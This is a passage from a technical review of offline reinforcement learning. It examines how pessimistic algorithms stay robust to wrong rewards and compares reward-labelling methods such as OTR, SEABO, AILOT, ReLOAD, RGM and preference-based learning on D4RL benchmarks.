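Even with the reversed reward, the route to the key is the better choice as long as fewer than eight steps come before the lava on the other route. The route to the key is worth −0.92. Stepping into the lava earns 1, but the lava square has a value of −2 or lower, so that route is worth at most −1 plus 0.01 for each earlier step. Stronger pessimism widens the gap.

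The same reasoning applies to a hopper moving at 2 metres per second, which loses about 3 points per step under the reversed reward, or about 300 in discounted terms if it never stops. If falling ended the losses, falling at once would be the best policy. But Li and colleagues deleted the falls, so the recorded episodes stop without showing them, and an agent that falls reaches states the data do not cover. ATAC's settings allow value estimates for those states to drop to twice the worst discounted return that the training reward could produce, which makes continuing to hop the better choice.

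The deletion was necessary because a recorded fall counts as a known outcome, so an agent could stay within the data by falling over. D4RL also stores a placeholder instead of the state that follows a fall, so Li and colleagues had to delete the whole transition, not just the termination flag. The robustness they found in the hopper and walker therefore applies to data with these transitions removed.

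### The theorem and its assumptions

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this argument in two steps. They first show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody has given it a constraint:

maximise the return under the training reward, subject to never leaving the data

The second step concerns the data. Each reward in a set of possible training rewards has its own policies that solve the constrained problem. Let ε be the most that any of these policies falls short of the best possible return under the benchmark reward. In the paper's terms, the data then have a *positive bias* of 1/ε. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite, and any policy that optimises one of the training rewards while staying within the data is also optimal under the benchmark reward.

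Informally, the theorem states that a pessimistic algorithm trained on any reward in the set will learn a policy that is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data. It makes four main assumptions:

- The data cover everything that an optimal policy would do.
- The training rewards are bounded.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, and the dataset is large enough.
- The data have a strong positive bias for the set of rewards in question.

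The result depends mostly on the last assumption. If the data contain a safe but useless behaviour, such as standing still, then some reward will favour it and ε will be large. The proof also doesn't account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data. It covers nine algorithms, including ATAC and PSPI, but not IQL, CQL or the decision transformer.

Positive bias can arise in several ways. If an optimal policy produced all the data, the agent can stay within the data only by behaving optimally, which explains the results on expert data. The paper's other main example is *length bias*, where longer episodes come closer to optimal performance. In hopper-medium, the score of a recorded episode is almost proportional to its length. The termination rule creates this relationship, and the survival bonus strengthens it. All half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so that data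 has no length bias.

Positive bias in a dataset is different from data quality. The hopper-medium data come from a mediocre policy that often falls, but they have a strong positive bias once the falls are removed. An expert that occasionally takes a terrible action produces good data for imitation because such actions are rare. But since the data still include them, a wrong reward could lead a pessimistic agent to choose them every time.

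The theorem also implies that an agent will behave safely if its data contain only safe states and a safe policy can stay within them. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest with the normal reward. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method for each task. The evidence is preliminary because ATAC failed on all four tasks that involve moving in a circle and each result averages only three seeds.

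### Robot-arm tasks with a goal

The D4RL scores in these experiments all depend on the benchmark reward, but for the Meta-World experiments Li and colleagues measured success rates, which do not. For each of the 15 tasks, they recorded ten episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They then tested the agents on 50 new goals per seed.

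ATAC often succeeded with wrong rewards here too. When inserting a peg, it succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes with the benchmark reward, 88 per cent with zero rewards, 83 per cent with random rewards and 92 per cent with the reversed reward. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 58 per cent. The reward mattered more on other tasks. ATAC's success rate at pushing an object fell from 48 per cent with the benchmark reward to 27 per cent with the reversed one. On hand-insert, which involves inserting an object into a hole by hand, its success rate fell from 80 per cent with the benchmark reward to 36 per cent with zero rewards.

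A pessimistic agent avoids failure even with reversed rewards because the record of a failed episode stops at the time limit, leaving what comes next unknown, whereas a successful episode has a definite end. This is surprising because reversing the rewards should have made long failures attractive. The benchmark reward in this experiment ranged from −1 to 0, so the reversed reward was never negative, and a failed episode could accumulate it for 500 steps.

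Li and colleagues added that definite end by making episodes terminate at the goal. In the original Meta-World, successes and failures both last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data generally have no positive bias. Episodes in D4RL's AntMaze also end at the goal, so a similar effect is possible there, but neither this paper nor the constant-reward study tested AntMaze or Adroit.

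### Estimating positive bias

The theoretical ε is impractical to compute for a real dataset, so Li and colleagues propose an estimate based on trained agents:

estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_rand, J_neg), 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the benchmark returns of agents trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. The formula gives 1 if the lowest of these three returns is zero. Its value grows as the lowest return approaches J*, and is infinite if the two are equal.

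ATAC's normalised scores, with J* set to 100, illustrate the estimate. On hopper-medium, the worst of the three scores is 91.5, so the estimate is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 11.8. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the worst is 41.0, so the estimate is 100 / (100 − 41.0), or about 1.7. On hopper-expert, all three scores are above 100, so the estimate is infinite.

The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. For hopper-medium, it drops from 11.8 to 2.1 when calculated from IQL's scores instead of ATAC's. The estimate also leaves out the score with the benchmark reward, so a low value does not mean that the reward helped. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, including the benchmark one, yet the estimate is 1.02, about as low as for a dataset where success depends entirely on the reward. To interpret the estimate, a reader also needs the scores for the benchmark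 reward and for behaviour cloning. In *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, the web page that accompanies the paper, Li, Misra and colleagues encourage researchers to publish the estimate with new benchmarks.

### When a dataset cannot test its reward

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored 92.3 when trained with random numbers as rewards and 84.8 with the benchmark reward. A score of 92 with a newly written reward would therefore be no evidence that the new reward is good, and the benchmark reward's lower score is weak evidence that it is bad. On a dataset like this, pessimism and the data can produce a high score even when the reward is uninformative.

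The reward matters much more when the data contain several kinds of behaviour that an agent could sustain. This helps explain why, on hopper-medium-replay, Shin and colleagues found no degradation with AWR while Li and colleagues found large losses with ATAC. AWR's return with the benchmark reward corresponds to a score of only 33, so its return had little room to fall. ATAC scored 101.5 and lost between 24 and 53 points. A stronger algorithm can make more use of varied data, but only with an accurate reward. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting more diverse data can even hurt without a good reward.

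Later work on TD3+BC supports the idea that the reward's effect depends on the data. TD3+BC's setting, also called α, controls how much the policy relies on learned values instead of imitation. A higher α gives the reward more influence, whereas in CQL a higher α means more pessimism. *Expert or Not?* (Asadulaev, Karray and Takac, 2025) tried 12 values of α on D4RL's locomotion data. Raising α improved scores on the lower-quality datasets, but it lowered scores or made no difference on the high-quality ones.

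Asadulaev and colleagues also propose a way to judge a dataset without training a full agent. They learn a value function for the recorded behaviour and use it to measure how far the recorded actions differ from random ones. On the locomotion tasks, this measure correlated strongly with the scores of several offline algorithms. Because the value function is learned from the recorded rewards, the measure assesses the data and the reward together. One problem Li and colleagues left for future work was how to estimate positive bias separately, without training agents on wrong rewards.

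## Rewards computed from demonstrations

When a dataset contains several kinds of behaviour, the agent needs a signal that separates the good behaviour from the rest. A demonstration, meaning a recording of the task done well, can provide one. Researchers discard the stored rewards and relabel every transition in the dataset by how closely it resembles one or a few demonstrations. They then train an ordinary offline algorithm on the relabelled data.

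The demonstration alone is not enough to imitate, because a policy cloned from a single hopper episode has no example to follow once a small error takes the hopper off the demonstrated path. The larger dataset contains many states off that path, and the new reward labels help the algorithm find the recorded actions that lead back to it.

### Optimal Transport Reward labelling

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR). Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, like reshaping one pile of sand into another. In OTR, the two piles are the states in a recorded trajectory and the states in the demonstration. The method has six steps:

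1. *Cost matrix.* For a trajectory of T states and a demonstration of T′ states, compute a table C. The entry C(t, t′) is the distance between recorded state t and expert state t′. OTR uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two state vectors and ignores their lengths.
2. *Transport plan.* Find the table of weights μ that makes the sum of C(t, t′) × μ(t, t′) as small as possible. The weights for each recorded state must add up to 1/T, and those for each expert state to 1/T′, so the plan has to use the whole demonstration.
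3. *Reward.* Give recorded state t the reward r(t) = −[C(t, 1)μ(t, 1) + … + C(t, T′)μ(t, T′)], which is the negative of its share of the total cost.
4. *Squashing.* Replace r with α · exp(βr), which is always positive. For AntMaze this is 5 · exp(T · r), and for locomotion 5 · exp(5 · T · r / number of motors).
5. *Rescaling.* For locomotion, multiply the rewards by 1,000 and divide them by the gap between the highest and lowest returns in the dataset. For AntMaze, subtract 2 from every reward, where IQL normally subtracts 1.
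6. *Training.* Run IQL with its usual settings.

Solving step 2 exactly would be slow, so Luo and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds a close approximation. Labelling a million steps takes about a minute, compared with 20 minutes for training IQL. OTR compares only states, so it does not need the expert's actions. If there are several demonstrations, it computes a set of rewards for each trajectory from each demonstration and keeps the set with the highest total.

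### A three-step example

Suppose the state is a position on a line. The expert visits 0, 2 and 4 metres, and a recorded agent visits 0, 1 and 2 metres. Cosine distance is not useful on a line, so this example uses squared distance as the cost.

| | Expert at 0 | Expert at 2 | Expert at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Agent at 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent at 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each state has a weight of 1/3. The optimal plan pairs the states in order, with a transport cost of (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or 1.67. The next-best pairing has a cost of 3. The agent's three rewards are therefore 0, −1/3 and −4/3. The AntMaze squashing function turns them into 5.0, 1.8 and 0.1, and subtracting 2 gives 3.0, −0.2 and −1.9.

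The agent's last position gets the lowest reward, even though the expert passed through that point. The plan pairs the expert's visit to 2 metres with the agent's middle state, so it has to pair the expert's finish at 4 metres with the agent's last position. This penalises the agent for falling behind.

However, the plan ignores time. An agent that moved backwards through 2, 1 and 0 metres would get the same reward at each position as one that moved forwards. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls this representation a "bag of states" because it records which states occurred but not their order. D4RL's locomotion states include velocities, which restore some information about direction.

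### OTR's scores on D4RL

Luo and colleagues compared IQL trained on the benchmark reward with IQL trained on OTR labels from a single demonstration, using ten random seeds. The totals were close. OTR scored 685.5 against 692.4 over nine locomotion datasets, 384.0 against 378.0 over six AntMaze datasets, and 122.2 against 118.1 over eight Adroit datasets. It scored higher on 11 of the 23 datasets:

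| Dataset | Benchmark reward | OTR | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 66.2 ± 5.7 | 78.7 ± 5.5 | 12.5 |
| pen-cloned | 37.3 | 46.9 ± 20.9 | 9.6 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 62.2 ± 13.8 | 68.9 ± 13.6 | 6.7 |
| antmaze-large-play | 39.6 ± 5.8 | 45.3 ± 6.9 | 5.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 86.7 ± 5.3 | 89.6 ± 3.0 | 2.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 91.5 ± 14.3 | 93.2 ± 20.6 | 1.7 |
| door-human | 4.3 | 5.9 ± 2.7 | 1.6 |
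| walker2d-medium | 78.3 ± 8.7 | 79.4 ± 1.4 | 1.1 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 70.0 ± 10.9 | 70.4 ± 4.8 | 0.4 |
| hammer-human | 1.4 | 1.8 ± 1.4 | 0.4 |
| relocate-human | 0.10 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the standard deviations describe ten independent seeds, only the hopper-medium gain is clearly larger than the noise, at about five standard errors. The gain on large-play is about two standard errors, and the others are smaller. Some of OTR's losses are just as clear, at 9.9 points on hopper-medium-replay, 4.1 on halfcheetah-medium and 4.1 on umaze.

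With TD3+BC in place of IQL, OTR's locomotion total was 656.9, against 692.3 for the benchmark reward. OTR scored higher only on the three hopper datasets. The evidence therefore supports the paper's main claim, that one demonstration can roughly replace the benchmark reward, better than it supports any claim that OTR improves on that reward.

Luo and colleagues also tested a uniform plan, which spreads each recorded state's weight equally over the whole demonstration. In the three-step example, this would reverse the order of the rewards and favour the agent's last position, because 2 metres is the middle of the expert's route. The change had less effect on D4RL, where the nine uniform-plan scores add up to 661, about 25 points below OTR's total. Hopper-medium-replay accounts for 15 of those points. On hopper-medium, the uniform plan scored slightly higher than OTR, at 80.5. Much of OTR's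 performance there must come from general resemblance to the demonstration.

The squashing function matters about as much as the transport plan. With ten demonstrations, changing both α and β from 5 to 1 lowered the locomotion total from 694 to 646. That drop is far larger than the difference between OTR and the benchmark reward, although Luo and colleagues conclude that OTR is not sensitive to these settings.

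### Nearest neighbours: SEABO

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, replace the transport plan with a search for the nearest expert transition. If d is the distance to it, the reward is

r = α · exp(−β · d / number of motors)

SEABO labels each recorded transition independently, so it can label incomplete trajectories. It usually compares the state, action and next state together, which distinguishes passing through a position from stopping there. If it compared positions alone, the agent's last state in the three-step example would get the full reward.

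With one demonstration and five seeds, SEABO raised IQL's locomotion total from 692.4 to 713.3 and TD3+BC's from 692.3 to 723.5. With IQL it also raised the AntMaze total from 378.0 to 400.8 and the Adroit total from 116.4 to 153.6. Nearly all of the Adroit gain came from the two pen datasets.

SEABO averaged 64.5 on Franka Kitchen, compared with 53.3 for IQL trained on the benchmark reward. The largest gain was on the *partial* dataset, where the score rose from 46.3 to 71.0, equivalent to one more completed subtask per episode. On *complete*, SEABO scored 67.5, only slightly above behaviour cloning's 65.0. Lyu and colleagues report that SEABO did not perform strongly on some high-precision tasks, such as furniture assembly.

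SEABO's results also depend on the search method used to find the nearest point in the demonstration. Two standard methods, KD-tree and Ball-tree, gave locomotion totals of 713.3 and 712.1, but a third, HNSW, gave only 386.4. All three search the same short demonstration, so they should find nearly the same neighbours. Lyu and colleagues found that HNSW gave high rewards to only a few transitions, and they suggest that its settings may need tuning. A difference in the scale of the distances would have the same effect, because the exponential turns moderately larger distances into much smaller rewards.

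### A learned measure of distance: AILOT

A weakness of OTR is that two states can be close numerically but many steps apart, such as two points on opposite sides of a maze wall. *Align Your Intents* (Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues, 2024) argues that OTR's results can vary drastically with the choice of distance. The paper's method, AILOT, first learns a map ψ from states to a new space, called the space of intents. It trains ψ on the unlabelled data as part of a value function that estimates how many steps separate two states, so the squared distance between two mapped states grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them.

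AILOT solves the same transport problem as OTR, but with the cost

‖ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(eⱼ)‖² + ‖ψ(sᵢ₊ₖ) − ψ(eⱼ₊ₖ)‖²

where s is a recorded state, e is an expert state and k is a small number of steps. The second term compares where the agent and the expert go next, so a backwards journey no longer matches a forwards one. AILOT also leaves out the part of the demonstration that precedes the expert state closest to the agent's starting point. An agent that starts halfway along the route therefore doesn't lose reward for missing the first half.

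Bobrin and colleagues also used a demonstration of a hopper doing a backflip, with a dataset of random behaviour. A demonstration can specify behaviour like this without a new reward formula, but D4RL's normalised score cannot measure whether the agent learned it.

### Random networks: ReLOAD

*From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) computes rewards without measuring distances between states. Its method, ReLOAD, uses two neural networks that take a state and the next state as input. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs using only transitions from the demonstration. The second network's error should therefore be smaller on transitions that resemble the demonstration, and the reward is the negative of the squared error. ReLOAD then squashes and rescales these rewards much as OTR does, and subtracts 3 from every AntMaze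 reward. Training the second network and labelling a dataset take less than a minute.

Chaudhary and Behera offer a proof that the average error is higher over the broad dataset than over the expert data. They assume that the error is higher on some of the non-expert transitions, but then treat the average over all non-expert transitions as at least that high. Low errors on the remaining transitions could lower the average, so the case for ReLOAD depends on its experiments.

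The table compares the four methods, each using one demonstration, with IQL trained on the benchmark reward. The AILOT and ReLOAD scores come from Chaudhary and Behera, who used ten seeds. The first column gives the score of the best episode in each dataset, as reported by Lyu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Best episode | Benchmark reward | OTR | SEABO | AILOT | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
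| halfcheetah-medium | 45.0 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 42.4 | 44.2 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 92.8 | 86.7 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| hopper-medium | 99.5 | 66.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 98.6 | 94.7 | 84.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 116.0 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 103.4 | 104.8 |
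| walker2d-medium | 92.0 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 78.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.0 | 109.6 | 109.3 | 110.9 | 110.2 | 110.5 |
| Total | 785.2 | 692.4 | 685.5 | 713.3 | 732.8 | 733.2 |

On AntMaze, Chaudhary and Behera report totals of 391.3 for the benchmark reward, 427.9 for AILOT and 424.7 for ReLOAD. On Adroit, the totals are 118.1, 162.2 and 165.9.

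### The state of the field

Zhu and colleagues cover work available up to April 2026. They treat offline reward labelling as one of several uses of optimal transport in reinforcement learning, alongside limiting how far a policy drifts from its data and preparing it for changes in the environment. They don't rank the methods by performance, because results depend heavily on the tasks and experimental settings.

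They list two open problems: aligning whole trajectories efficiently, and "mass mismatch", which arises when two distributions should not match in full. In AntMaze, for example, a recorded journey that covers only the first half of the route is useful for stitching, but OTR must still pair some of its states with the second half of the demonstration, which lowers their rewards. AILOT's shortened demonstration solves this for journeys that start late, but not for those that stop early.

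### Do these rewards outperform the benchmark's?

On locomotion, policies trained with rewards from AILOT and ReLOAD outscored those trained with the benchmark reward by about 40 points in total, or 4.5 points per dataset. The scores were computed from the benchmark reward, so the gain shows at most that the substitute rewards were easier to learn from, not that they described the task better.

The three hopper datasets account for 19 of SEABO's 21 points of improvement, 32 of AILOT's 40 and 27 of ReLOAD's 41. With the benchmark reward, other methods score higher than IQL on the hopper. In the experiments with wrong rewards, ATAC scored 84.8 on hopper-medium and 101.5 on hopper-medium-replay with the benchmark reward, higher than the scores for all four substitute rewards. On hopper-medium-expert, Luo and colleagues report 110.9 for cloning only the best 10 per cent of episodes, which is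 also higher than all four.

The researchers still used the benchmark reward to choose the demonstration. For locomotion and Adroit, they took the episode with the highest return in the dataset. For AntMaze, Luo and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues took an episode that reached the goal. Luo and colleagues say they did this for ease of evaluation and that a user could supply a demonstration separately.

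This choice adds a lot of information on hopper-medium. The recorded episodes score 44.3 on average, while the best one scores 99.5. If that episode lasted all 1,000 steps, the hopper travelled 17.7 metres at 2.2 metres per second, close to the average recorded speed of 2.1. The demonstration therefore shows the usual gait without a fall. The researchers used the benchmark reward to find a rare success among about 2,200 episodes, then rewarded the agent for resembling it.

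A demonstration can also limit an agent's performance if the data contain nothing better to copy. On halfcheetah-medium, where the best recorded episode scored 45.0, IQL scored 47.4 with the benchmark reward, while OTR and SEABO stayed below 45. AILOT and ReLOAD exceeded the best episode's score by about 3 points, so the demonstration is not a strict upper limit.

The researchers also adjusted the substitutes more than the benchmark reward:

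- OTR uses a different squashing function for AntMaze than for locomotion.
- SEABO has special settings for two hopper datasets with IQL and two walker datasets with TD3+BC. For AntMaze it uses a larger β and subtracts 1, and for Adroit it changes both the formula and the inputs to the search.
- ReLOAD changes IQL itself. It uses a temperature of 6 for locomotion, where Luo and colleagues used 3. The temperature controls how strongly the policy favours actions with high estimated values. The benchmark-reward scores in the comparison are the same as those Luo and colleagues reported at a temperature of 3.

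The special settings account for only part of the gains. On hopper-medium-replay, for example, SEABO scored 87.2 with its standard settings and 92.7 with the special ones. But someone without a benchmark reward would have no score to use in choosing the settings.

None of the papers on the four methods reports a control in which every transition gets the same positive reward. Such a control matters for the hopper and walker because the squashed rewards are always positive, and even a constant positive reward encourages survival in those tasks.

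The closest test is UDS, a baseline that keeps the benchmark rewards for the demonstration and gives every other transition the lowest reward in the environment. UDS scored 494.9 in total with IQL, only slightly above behaviour cloning's 466.7. OTR's total was 685.5, which suggests that its labels carry useful information. The comparison doesn't establish this for the hopper, because the lowest reward there can be negative, which would encourage falling instead of survival.

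AntMaze provides better evidence because its score is the success rate. Averaged over the six datasets, the gain over the benchmark reward was 1.0 percentage point for OTR, 3.8 for SEABO, 5.6 for ReLOAD and 6.1 for AILOT. These gains support the view that the single point awarded at the goal is hard to learn from. The new formulas may not be solely responsible, because the agents were also given a complete trajectory identified as successful, while IQL with the benchmark reward was not.

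### Correcting an imperfect reward

The methods above ignore any reward that already exists, even if part of it is right. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, instead keep the existing reward and learn a correction. Their method, Reward Gap Minimization (RGM), trains on

corrected reward = given reward + Δr(state, action, given reward)

It defines the reward gap as the difference between how often the expert visits each state and action and how often a policy trained on the corrected reward would. Finding the best correction involves two nested problems:

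1. The inner problem finds a policy that earns a high corrected reward without straying far from the data. Its solution includes a value function V, which gives each recorded transition a weight proportional to exp[(corrected reward + γV(s′) − V(s))/α]. The weight estimates how much more often the new policy would make that transition than the data do.
2. The outer problem adjusts Δr to bring these weights closer to the expert's. A separate network estimates the expert's weights by learning to distinguish expert transitions from the rest of the data.

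The final policy imitates the recorded actions in proportion to the weights from the inner problem. None of this requires running the policy in the simulator. RGM updates the correction with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller than the value function's, which keeps the inner solution roughly up to date.

A small grid world shows why it can help to keep the given reward. That reward penalised squares with fire, but it also penalised a harmless square. From one expert path, RGM learned to correct the false penalty while still avoiding the fires. A single safe path cannot show where all the fires are, so that information had to come from the given reward.

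### RGM with partly correct, reversed and sparse rewards

For locomotion, Li, Hu and colleagues reversed the sign of either a random half of the benchmark rewards or all of them. They gave RGM one trajectory from D4RL's expert data and used five seeds. The table shows averages over 12 datasets, calculated from the individual dataset scores. Some differ from the paper's own averages, including the last column, where the paper reports 41.9 for RGM.

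| Method | Benchmark reward | Half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 22.5 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 61.3 | 35.5 | 1.5 |
| RGM | 54.0 | 51.7 | 44.4 |

RGM is much more robust to a bad reward than the other three methods, but it does worse than they do with the benchmark reward. With the sign of every reward reversed, it beats behaviour cloning, which averages 39.5, by only 5 points.

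The half-reversed reward is less informative than its description as "partially correct" suggests. If each label is equally likely to keep or change its sign, the expected reward for every action is zero. RGM may recover some of the lost information, because its correction depends on the given reward as well as the state and action. A hopper moving forward normally earns a positive reward, so a negative label there has probably been reversed.

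The other methods may also have had poor settings for these tests. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored 4.1 with reversed rewards here but about 43 in the earlier survival-instinct study, which tuned CQL's pessimism for each reward. The half-cheetah has no falls to delete, so tuning probably explains much of the difference.

Li, Hu and colleagues tested RGM with sparse rewards on AntMaze's medium maze. It succeeded in 13.7 per cent of episodes on the *play* dataset and 3.3 per cent on *diverse*, while IQL, CQL and TD3+BC never succeeded. But the other methods trained without the usual step of subtracting 1 from each reward. With that step, IQL succeeds about 70 per cent of the time on an earlier version of the same datasets. RGM also had 30 successful demonstrations, which the researchers obtained by training IQL on a dense reward. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that RGM solves the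 problem of sparse rewards.

RGM did better on two robot-arm tasks from robomimic. It lifted a cube in 90.3 per cent of episodes and moved a can to its target in 66.7 per cent, compared with 87.3 and 64.7 per cent for the best of the other methods. RGM's expert data for these tasks contained 9,666 steps for the cube and 23,207 for the can, all from a skilled human operator, so the small gains came with substantial extra information.

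A reward can also be imperfect because it comes from another task. Li, Hu and colleagues tested this by combining data for a target task, such as standing, with data and rewards from a related one, such as running. RGM had one expert trajectory for the target task. Across six such combinations, it earned an average return of 667 on the target task's own reward, compared with 495 for CDS, a method for sharing data between tasks.

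RGM's average locomotion score rose from 51.4 with 10 expert trajectories to 56.5 with 40 and 70.6 with 80. With 80 trajectories, RGM scored 109.1 on walker2d-random, although the original data contain only random behaviour. RGM adds the demonstrations to its training data, so the agent had up to 80,000 steps of expert walking to imitate directly.

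## Rewards learned from preferences between behaviours

Picking the better of two short recordings is often easier than giving a demonstration, which requires someone who can already do the task. Preference-based methods fit a reward function to these choices and use it to relabel the dataset. The recordings come from the same dataset, so nobody has to run the robot to produce them.

### From comparisons to a reward

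Each recording is a segment, typically 50 or 100 steps long, cut from a trajectory in the dataset. The reward model is a neural network that takes a state, and often the action too, and puts out a number. Adding up its outputs over segments A and B gives two sums, R_A and R_B. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts them into the probability that a person prefers B:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

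Suppose the network's outputs add up to 2 for A and 3 for B. The predicted probability that the person chooses B is then 20.1 / (7.4 + 20.1), or 0.73. Training minimises −log P for the choice the person made, which is 0.31 if they chose B and 1.31 if they chose A. The network therefore changes more when the person makes the less probable choice.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the network added 10 to every step of two 50-step segments, both sums would rise by 500 and the probability would still be 0.73. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the size of a constant added to every step's reward. For the hopper, a positive constant encourages survival and a negative one can encourage falling. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) suggests extending finished episodes with zero-reward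 steps as a partial remedy. Comparisons that include these steps show how ending an episode compares with continuing it.

The preference labels only loosely determine the scale of the learned reward. Doubling every output in the example would raise the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. If the labels never contradict one another, larger outputs always fit them better, so the final scale depends partly on when training stops.

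The researcher relabels the dataset by running the network on every recorded transition, so a few dozen comparisons can produce a million reward labels.

### Choosing which segments to compare

For many pairs of segments, a label teaches the reward network little because the network already predicts which segment will be preferred. Shin and colleagues developed a method for choosing which pairs to label. They train seven reward networks from different random starting points. If a fraction p of the networks predicts a preference for segment A, the disagreement about that pair is p(1 − p), which is zero when all the networks agree and highest when they split evenly. The pair with the most disagreement is labelled next, the networks are retrained, and the process repeats.

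A second rule, information gain, also uses each network's confidence. It favours pairs on which the networks make confident but contradictory predictions over pairs on which their predictions are all uncertain.

For most of their experiments, Shin and colleagues replaced the person with a simulation that always preferred the segment with the higher benchmark return. The mazes needed only 10 to 15 comparisons. For the half-cheetah, they started with 50 comparisons and added 10 more each round.

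The table shows the returns of agents trained with AWR, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the benchmark reward scores 100. The last column gives the score for the better of the two constant rewards on the same scale, calculated from the results of the earlier test.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 12.8 |
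| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | −11.5 |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 80.0 |
| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 75.0 |
| hopper-medium | 90.4 | 93.6 | 91.7 | 103.6 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 104.3 | 176.4 | 124.6 | 105.7 |

The maze results are the most convincing because a constant reward is useless there, yet rewards learned from a few comparisons recovered most of the benchmark reward's performance. On hopper-medium, however, all three learned rewards did worse than a constant reward.

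The advantage of disagreement over random pairs depends on the algorithm. When Shin and colleagues replaced AWR with CQL on maze2d-medium, disagreement scored 33.1, random pairs 41.1 and information gain 115.4.

### How large are the gains above 100?

The scores above 100 make the agents look better than they are. On halfcheetah-random, a score of 113.7 corresponds to a return of about 52, compared with 11 for the agent trained on the benchmark reward. That difference amounts to about two metres of travel in 50 seconds. On D4RL's own scale, the two agents score 2.7 and 2.3, and a half-cheetah that does nothing also scores 2.3. The score of 176.4 on halfcheetah-expert corresponds to a D4RL score of about 11, while good algorithms score above 90 on the same data.

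In the kitchen, the agent trained on the benchmark reward completed only about 0.3 subtasks per episode. The other agent's score of 158.8 corresponds to about 0.48.

Each figure is also an average of only three seeds, so one lucky run can raise it considerably. Shin and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which for three seeds gives two-thirds of the weight to the middle score. By that measure, the halfcheetah-random score falls from 113.7 to 101.6. On kitchen-complete, the ranking of the two query rules reverses, with information gain falling from 158.8 to 102.8 and disagreement rising from 105.0 to 138.5.

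### Why a copy might train better than the original

The simulated labels came from the benchmark return, so a reward fitted to them cannot contain any information about the task that the benchmark reward lacks. If it trains better agents, the reason must lie in how the algorithm learns from it. There are four main candidates:

- *Noise.* The learned reward is no better, and some datasets exceed 100 by chance.
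- *Scale and offset.* The learned reward has a different size or a different average, which changes how pessimistic the algorithm is or how much it values survival.
- *Earlier credit.* The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the sum over a segment, so the network cannot tell which step earned the points. It may reward the approach to a goal as well as the arrival.
- *Smoothness.* A network fitted to a few comparisons tends to replace sudden jumps in the reward with gradual slopes, which may be easier for a value function to represent.

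Larger evaluations suggest that most of the small gains are noise. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, fitted rewards to 60 simulated comparisons on each of 12 D4RL tasks and trained IQL with five seeds. On average across the tasks, the learned rewards did as well as the benchmark reward or slightly worse. If copying a reward generally improved it, this average should have shown a gain.

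When replacing the benchmark reward with a learned one changes a score hugely, the cause is more likely the reward's scale or offset than a better description of the task. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained three algorithms on the benchmark reward and on rewards fitted to simulated and human comparisons. On the Adroit pen-expert dataset, CQL scored −1.4 with the benchmark reward and 138.3 with the reward fitted to simulated comparisons, while TD3+BC scored 122.5 and 14.4. A reward that described the task better should have helped both algorithms.

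CQL's score of −1.4 is a failed run, since even behaviour cloning does well on expert pen data. The pen task's benchmark reward has large values, which weaken CQL's pessimism. A learned reward with smaller values would keep the agent closer to the expert data. CQL also scored above 120 with rewards fitted to human comparisons, so the content of the labels seems to have mattered little. This explanation does not account for TD3+BC's collapse. Rescaling the benchmark reward to the learned reward's mean and range, then training again, would test the explanation.

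AntMaze gives no benchmark reward until the ant reaches the goal, so a learned reward could help by giving credit earlier. With a reward network that scores single steps, trained on simulated comparisons, TD3+BC improved from 70.8 to 93.5 on umaze and from 44.8 to 73.2 on umaze-diverse. But IQL's average over the six mazes barely changed, from 57.2 to 58.9, and CQL's fell from 50.7 to 29.3. Earlier credit may have helped TD3+BC in the small mazes, but it did not make AntMaze easier in general.

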